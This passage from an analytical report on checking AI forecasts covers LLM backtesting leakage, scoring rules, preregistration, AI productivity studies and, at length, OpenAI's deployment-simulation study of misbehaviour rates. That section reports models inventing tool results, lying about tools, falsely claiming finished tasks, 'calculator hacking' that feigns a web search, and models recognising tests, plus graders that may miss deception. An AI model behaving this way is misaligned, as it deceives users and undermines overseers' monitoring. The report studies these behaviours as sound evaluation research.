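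The analyst's knowledge of what happened can also influence the choice of curve, starting date or excluded models, and splitting the data by date doesn't remove that influence.

When a language model makes the predictions, its training data may contain the answers. A model trained in August may have memorised the outcome when asked to predict, "as of January", what will happen by June. The usual check is whether the model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions.

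The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage fades with time. Leakage produces the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to distinguish leakage from this advantage using only forecasts and outcomes, no matter how many questions there are.

They then created a test case with a known right answer. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, except that one copy's training text included news-style articles stating the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other's included the same articles with the outcomes removed. They randomly varied the number of articles per question across 988 questions. With no articles about a question, the two copies forecast about equally well. With 64 articles, the average squared error was 0.063 lower for the copy trained on the outcomes.

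A small leak can make a model look much more accurate than it is. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the squared error falls to (1 − w)² of what it would have been without the leak. For example, a model that gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The reduction is largest where the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. In the experiment, 64 articles reduced the error by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

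Measuring leakage therefore requires outside information. One source is a known cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around that date, while memorised outcomes stop there, so a sudden drop in accuracy suggests leakage. In the experiment, accuracy dropped by 0.052 for the informed copy and by 0.012 for the other. Another source is a similar model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. The change in its accuracy over time gives an estimate of how much legitimate knowledge fades, and any further drop in the tested model suggests leakage.

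Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to real models. Five models had suspicious raw scores, but none showed significant leakage when compared with a matched model. When they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time, they found a drop of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. But this result relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. Where possible, they prefer to test models on events that haven't happened yet, because no training data can contain the outcomes.

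### Scoring the predictions

A *skill score* compares a metric's error with that of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (metric's error / baseline's error)

A perfect metric has a skill of 1, a metric as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. On the other developer's models, the retry rate was off by 23 points and the naive baseline by 5, so the retry rate's skill was 1 − 23/5 = −3.6.

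The choice of baseline can greatly change how good a method looks. Kearns's method has a skill of 1 − 1.156/3.561 = 0.68 compared with a prediction from model size alone, but 1 − 1.156/1.473 = 0.22 compared with the rival method. A report should therefore name its baseline, which should be the best simple prediction that the organisation could otherwise use.

Even a crude baseline can be hard to beat. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well eight language models could predict the performance of algorithms. Each model gave a range for each result and was scored on how well its ranges covered the true results. Random ranges scored 36.5%. Seven of the models scored lower, with a median of 13.9%. The eighth scored 39.4%, too close to the random score to count as a real advantage.

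If a metric gives probabilities, it should be *calibrated*, which means that, for example, events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. For the other developer's models, when the retry rate forecasts a 20% chance of failure, the actual failure rate is close, at 15%, but when it forecasts 80%, the actual rate is only 45%. Calibration isn't enough, because forecasting a 38% chance of failure for every run by the old agent would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell good runs from bad ones.

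A *proper scoring rule* takes account of both. It gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

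The expected Brier score is lowest when the forecast q equals the true probability p. Expected absolute error doesn't have this property. If a run has a 20% chance of failing, an honest forecast of 20% has an expected absolute error of 0.32, but a forecast of 0% has one of only 0.20. Anyone judged on absolute error would therefore learn to forecast 0% for rare failures. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.16 compared with 0.20 for the forecast of 0%.

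On the old agent's runs, the retry rate's forecasts of 80% and 20% have an average Brier score of 0.160, compared with 0.236 for forecasting 38% every time. On the other developer's models, the corresponding scores are 0.274 and 0.224. The metric's skill falls from about 0.3 to about −0.2.

### How many independent cases a test has

Models in the same family share training data, methods and often weaknesses, so a metric that misjudges one will tend to misjudge the others. A test on n models in families of m, where the errors of two models in the same family have correlation ρ, carries about as much information as

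n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 40 models in five families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5, that is 40/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 40/4.5, or about 9. The true margin of error is about twice what a calculation with 40 independent models would give.

Testing more models from the same five families hardly helps. Even with 100 models in each family, the test would provide as much information as fewer than 10 independent models. Adding eight models from a sixth family would raise the equivalent number of independent models from 8.9 to 10.7. The same formula applies to repeated runs on the same task and to many transcripts from the same user.

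Sample size also limits what a team can conclude when it finds no cases of an event. If the event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A team that reads 300 transcripts and finds no forbidden deletions can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 transcripts without a deletion, and more if many came from the same tasks.

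Comparisons have a similar limit, which a report can state as the smallest effect the test would probably have detected. Zhang and Stadie put this at 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, for the comparisons of leading models at their own cutoffs. Some of those tests could have missed leakage as large as the 0.063 that Zhang and Stadie produced with 64 articles per question, so finding no significant leakage doesn't mean that the models have none.

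### Preregistration

In *preregistration*, a team records its metric, its test and the result that would count as failure before it sees the test data. This keeps the metric fixed and stops the team from presenting a lucky finding as a prediction. It works in medicine and psychology largely because the data don't exist yet when the plan is registered. A team with old transcripts and a language model that labels them, however, can run the analysis in private, adjust the prompt until it likes the answer, and only then register the plan.

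Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering an analysis before the model it will run on is released. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first one that does. An outsider should be able to tell from the plan whether any new model qualifies. Their template covers the full prompts, the model's settings, the exact dataset, the formula for the result, the statistical test and the treatment of unusable answers, including how many a model can give before the researchers move on to the next model.

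The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers presumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9% of the time for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers registered the experiment in March 2026, before the last six models came out. On the first of those models, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model no longer did.

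Waiting for the next model therefore seems to remove many false results, but around a quarter remain. The figure for the diaries may also overstate how well the method works. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A fair coin would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so some of the false effects were probably noise that wouldn't have recurred anyway. They set the threshold low on purpose, to catch small effects, and report that the protocol remained useful in several stress tests.

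The retry-rate team could likewise specify in its plan what counts as a retry, the five-retry threshold, the failure rates of 80% and 20%, and how to mark runs as failures. It would also specify the test cases, perhaps 500 random runs from each of the next three models, and a baseline prediction that each model will fail as often as the one before. It might count the metric as failed if its Brier skill is below 0.1 overall, or if its predicted failure rate is more than five percentage points off for any of the three models. The team should also decide in advance what to do if the metric fails, such as dropping the release criterion.

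If the test data already exist, someone outside the team should hold them and run the frozen metric once. Someone outside the team should also hold the plan. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes an easier method, in which the researchers stored each plan with its date and a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits the file. They note that these are their own local records, not entries in an independent registry. A hash proves that a plan is unchanged only if somebody else saw the hash before the test.

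Numerical limits set before the test make failures hard to explain away. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, the researchers wrote down the direction and permitted range of each result after their last development run, along with the text they would publish if each claim failed. They then opened the test data once, and nine of the 13 results came out as specified. Knowing about the other four helps readers judge how far to trust the nine. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also lists every failed prediction, and it separates predictions fixed before scoring from exploratory analyses and from claims made after seeing the result. If a clear trend misses its registered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend.

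A few groups have preregistered predictions about models that didn't exist yet, as OpenAI did for misbehaviour rates. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* did so for benchmark scores. The researchers later checked these predictions on newly released models, judged them "reasonable" and found them more accurate than predictions from training compute, although those for one prompting method were "a bit off". With a numerical pass mark, readers could have determined whether "a bit off" was a failure.

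## OpenAI's test of misbehaviour rates predicted from past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published *deployment simulation*, a method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have the new model reply to old conversations, count its bad replies, and compare that count with the model's behaviour after release.

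### How deployment simulation works

1. The team draws a uniform random sample of user messages from conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
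4. The team adds any new kind to its list and freezes a *grader* for each kind, which is OpenAI's word for a model judge. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the predicted rate.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

For example, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce harassing content in 36.5 of every 100,000 replies, but after release the grader flagged 63.4 per 100,000.

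The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

Real conversations have an advantage over invented test questions, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as coming from a test or a real user, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

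### How blind the predictions were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the series, so the four releases gave three sets of forecasts. Each set covered 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content such as hate speech and nine mostly for deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

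The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes already existed. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. They describe this as before the release, but *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the outcome data cover 12 to 26 March. OpenAI had also published some forecasts on launch day in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

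A more important change came after the release, when the team made its simulation more realistic. This changed the forecasts, and the team registered the new ones on 20 April, more than three weeks after the test period ended. The team states that none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The main forecasts were therefore made after the release but, by the team's account, without knowledge of the outcome data. Outsiders cannot verify this because the data was on OpenAI's own systems.

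After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had favoured deployment simulation. One made a rival forecasting method look worse than it was. The other was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The paper reports the results with and without the mistakes.

### The three preregistered hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than a naive baseline, which assumed each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The second was that it would do better than a forecast from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

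The team scored each forecast by

score = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted rate and q is the observed one. Lower is better. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. It gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The simulation's forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5 (1.3 against 4.6 per 100,000), and its forecast for harassment was too low by a factor of only 1.7. The harassment error still costs about three times as much.

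To test each hypothesis, the researchers calculated the difference between the two methods' scores in every category. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the share of all possible ways of assigning plus and minus signs to these differences that would favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did.

| Forecasts | Against "same rate as the last model" | Against hard prompts |
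|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| 20 April forecasts, mistakes corrected | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.6567 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.0469 |

The first hypothesis was not supported at any stage. Correcting a single mistyped number changed the simulation's average score from slightly better than the naive baseline's to slightly worse.

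That doesn't prove that the simulation is no better than assuming no change, because two or three common behaviours largely determine the total. The simulation predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose from 268 with the old model to 322 with the new one. Without that category, the simulation would have been more accurate than assuming no change. However, it predicted lying about tools well, at 198 per 100,000, when the rate rose from 65 to 207. If that category were excluded instead, the simulation would have trailed the no-change assumption by two and a half times as much.

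The second hypothesis has some support, though less than p = 0.0469 suggests. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory, since they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecast from hard prompts was also easy to beat. The team produced it by fitting a line with two coefficients to test scores from just three earlier models, separately for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 11.4. A forecast of no change would have beaten the hard prompts by 95% as much as the simulation did, according to the published scores for the same nine categories.

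The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. A behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real conversations found nothing new, which fits the hypothesis if the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence that it can comes from one past case, *calculator hacking*, a new behaviour in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit of simulated replies would have caught this before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the case is weak evidence that the audit can find rarer behaviour.

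### Correlation, direction and the largest miss

The descriptive results look better. Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

Neither the correlation nor the median error shows that the simulation predicts better than the old rates do. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming the old rates don't change. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

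The simulation has a clearer advantage in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which the naive baseline can't do. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six failures were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could only predict a tie. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Including the deceptive behaviours, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

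The 92% figure pools 13 cases from three releases. Only four of those cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts, and all four were right, but a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the figure to the GPT-5.4 study alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also features the 92% and doesn't mention that the simulation failed to beat the old model's rates.

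For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than the naive baseline in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Looking only at large changes favours the simulation, because the naive baseline's error is the size of the change. A company also can't decide to trust the simulation only for those categories before the release, because nobody knows which changes are large until then.

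It can, however, sort the categories by the simulation's predicted change. The simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 published comparisons for disallowed content. The direction was right in 10 of those 12, so most of the advantage remains under this fairer test.

Those comparisons use simulated rates for both the new model and the old one, so some of the simulator's errors cancel out. Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate works less well. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted large changes in eight of the 20 categories and got the direction right in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), it predicted a fall, but the rate rose.

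The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and about three times GPT-5.2's rate.

### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This gives

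forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate in second simulation) × (rate in second simulation / actual rate)

The first factor compares two simulations with the same model and environment, so it reflects only the change in conversations. The second factor compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversations, so it reflects only the change in environment.

Suppose the actual rate of some behaviour is 20 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 10 and the forecast was 15. The environment halved the rate and the older conversations raised it by half, so the forecast is 25% too low. Because the two errors partly cancel, the forecast makes both parts of the method look more accurate than they are.

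For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this.

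This is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the second simulation needs conversations that don't exist until after release, so a company can use it to explain a bad forecast but not to prevent one. The small effect of changed conversations may also be specific to these releases, which came out within months of each other and were similar. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

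Conversations change even while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The team had sampled old conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Environments are harder to imitate for agents, because a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading and changing files as it goes. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the company wants to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

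They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff used its coding agent, Codex. Another model was given one real and one simulated ending for each session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team had tuned the prompts of both models over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell the endings apart. The study also includes forecasts for staff use of GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with what GPT-5.5 went on to do.

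### What the comparison can't detect

The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so a mistake they make equally often in both has no effect on the comparison. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 replies, and that its grader catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 30 of every 100,000 clean replies. The simulation predicts a rate of about 31 per 100,000 and the check after release finds the same rate, so the forecast looks perfect even though about 30 of every 31 flags are false.

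This is a realistic worry because many of the measured rates are below 20 per 100,000. The team reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier reports and acknowledges that they may be imperfect, but gives no error rates for them. OpenAI later found one such labelling problem in its hard-prompt tests of GPT-5.5, where a poor score for hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's rules allow. Human labels on random samples of both simulated and real replies would expose such errors.

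The graders for deceptive behaviour also read the model's written reasoning. If later models reason less openly, the graders will miss more deception both before and after release, and the forecasts will still look accurate.

The main test's results apply only to the kind of conversations in the sample, so they don't show how often GPT-5.4 misbehaves elsewhere. The team left out users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, API use, Codex, and conversations with attached files. People may well use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and businesses give models different work.

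The method also can't reliably detect rare disasters. OpenAI says its experiments could measure rates only down to about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

It is also unclear what result would have changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's system card treats the forecasts as a sign that GPT-5.4 was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour, but doesn't give a number for "very significant". Extremist content was later measured at 5.6 times its old rate and lying about tools at 3.2 times, though both were still rare, at 4.6 and 207 per 100,000 replies. Because no threshold was set in advance, readers can't tell whether the reassurance was wrong.

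Outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private. Readers can use the published tables to recalculate the scores and try other comparisons, and the team deserves credit for including the numbers that count against its method. But readers can't check the sampling, the graders' labels or when anyone first saw the outcomes.

### The test on public conversations

Outside evaluators would need a public substitute for OpenAI's data. The best-known candidate is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers gave users free access to the models then behind ChatGPT, and the users agreed to have their chats published. OpenAI had its newer models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

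For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and describe the average error for the same three GPT-5 models as roughly threefold. Individual estimates can be much further off: 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate, although they are much older than the behaviour. Old conversations can therefore sometimes expose a new model's distinctive faults.

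The estimates were worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report for all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are the agent-like ones. They call the 37-fold figure a comparison of "raw" errors, so a few categories with almost no cases in WildChat may have inflated it. The agent-like categories were also significantly worse on a separate measure that allows for small counts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

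An obvious reason is that WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even OpenAI's test measured agent-like behaviour in ChatGPT rather than Codex, where agents do far more. An evaluator who used WildChat to estimate how often a coding agent deceives its users would have no evidence that the estimate was even roughly right.

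Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In the five-model test, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of what to look for. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order almost matched that of Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). The agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that both methods mostly pick up common faults such as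 made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They had no real misbehaviour rates for the other companies' models, so they could check the ranking only against another test. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models best, since its conversations came from users of earlier OpenAI models.

An outside evaluator can therefore use public chats to look for new faults and to tell a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations from one that occurs in 100. But a threefold error is too large for judging whether a new model is better or worse than the last, because the typical rate changed only by a factor of about 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Developers could help a lot by regularly publishing the rates they measure after each release. An outsider who used GPT-5.2's real rates as predictions for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a median factor of about 1.5, as good as OpenAI's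 simulation, without access to any private conversations.

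## Productivity figures read from work records, compared with experiments

OpenAI could compare its predicted misbehaviour rates with real conversations a few weeks after release. Productivity figures are harder to check, because they depend on how long work would have taken without AI, and nobody did the work that way.

An experiment can supply the missing number by having people do some of their tasks without AI, but experiments are expensive and many developers no longer want to take part. Several organisations have therefore tried to estimate the time saved from records that already exist. The usual measure is the *time savings factor*:

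time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

### METR's transcript study

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published a study of 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January. GPT-4o summarised what the agent did in each transcript but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results. GPT-5's prompt excluded failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

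Deng measured the time people worked with AI by dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would be counted as working for 20 minutes. A window counted only once even if the person was using several agents. This method makes the factor too high when it misses time spent reading or testing code without typing, and too low when it counts ten minutes for a single short message.

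The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, but the extra tasks may be less valuable.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for eight more from the resulting code and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the human's. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged but double every time savings factor.

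The human estimates may also be wrong, because nobody timed the work without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used a separate set of 1,000 software tasks, for which developers' own estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual times. If the same were true of METR's staff, and the judge's estimates were related to the actual times only through the human estimates, the judge's correlation with the actual times would be 0.83 × 0.67 = 0.56.

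Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raises a person's productivity. One reason is that people don't use Claude Code all day. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with it at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where it makes no difference. The day's work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 20/8 = 2.5.

Some of that work wouldn't have been done without AI. The staff member who assessed eight pieces of work said this of three and a half of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken that person without AI. If the same were true of the researcher, only 8.5 of the 16 hours of coding would be work they would otherwise have done. Counting the rest as having no value gives a gain of (8.5 + 4)/8 = 1.6. The extra work presumably has some value, so the researcher's gain is between 1.6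 and 2.5 if the factor of 4 is right.

The bound is "soft" because the transcripts also leave out other uses of AI. A researcher who saved even more time with a chat assistant on other work could have an overall gain above the Claude Code factor, though Deng thinks this is unlikely for the seven staff members.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The time savings factor measures how much longer today's tasks would take without AI, but people choose those tasks knowing that AI is available. METR (2026) explains how much this can matter in a note on task substitution. In one example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and merge. A document takes one hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, so AI raises the engineer's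 daily output from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 8 hours without AI / 4.8 hours with AI | 1.67 times |
| Value produced, if value = √(documents × pull requests) | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 24 hours without AI / 8 hours with AI | 3 times |

The last of these, the time savings factor, is the highest. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering. The gain in value lies between the two time measures if people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value. Real people misjudge both the speedup and how best to divide their time, so the order can differ.

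METR calls a task that people do only because AI has reduced the time it takes a "Cadillac task". The more of these tasks a person does, the more the time savings factor can exceed the gain in value.

Anthropic used a similar method on 100,000 conversations from its Claude.ai chat service. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with Claude. The average estimated time saving was 80%, equivalent to a fivefold speedup. But the estimates left out any time people spent checking or revising Claude's work after the conversation.

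When Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on the 1,000 software tasks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' estimates. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. It had only the title and description of each task, whereas the developers knew the code. The test covered how long tasks take without AI, but Anthropic had no similar data for the time users spent with Claude.

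Anthropic then estimated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. In METR's rough reconstruction of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for types of task that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, and a fivefold speed-up on that work gives a total gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high because it assumes that AI speeds up all work of a given type as much as it speeds up the requests people bring to Claude. A translator, for example, might get a fivefold speed-up on the paragraphs they give Claude but still translate most contracts by hand.

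Failed tasks can also greatly reduce the estimated speedup. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude sped up tasks requiring a college degree by a factor of 12 and completed 66% of them successfully. If people had to do the other 34% from scratch, the overall factor would be 1/(1/12 + 0.34), or about 2.4. It would be higher if failed attempts still saved them some work.

Epoch AI applied METR's approach to finished code instead of transcripts. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up each contributor's hours for each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% was only two totals out of 101, but in the last quarter of 2025 the share was 1% of 578 totals, so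 the rise is probably real.

The level of the estimates is much less certain than their rise. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the work would have taken twice as long as estimated, the share of days with more than 24 hours of work would be 25% instead of 8%. Epoch AI also points out that METR's 34 human estimates don't validate Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch AI's judges read code changes and METR's judge read transcripts.

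None of these studies measured what people would have done without AI. Epoch AI says that engineers would have built less or built it differently, so it treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. METR gives the same warning in its study. Anthropic's economic estimate is more vulnerable to this problem because it converts the time saved on chosen tasks directly into extra output.

### METR's randomised trials

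In early 2025, METR ran an experiment, described by Willison at the time, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

AI tools have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. But what developers believed differed from what METR measured by about 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to distrust productivity figures based on people's impressions.

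In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero effect. As time savings factors, these are about 1.2 and 1.04, well below the factors of 1.5 to 13 from the transcripts.

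METR doesn't trust these results and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

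Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI is too short. Developers who ran several agents found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

The transcripts and the trial therefore miss different tasks. In this invented example, a developer has 40 hours of work to do, measured by how long it would take without AI:

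| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | In the transcripts? | In the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate changes to old code | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
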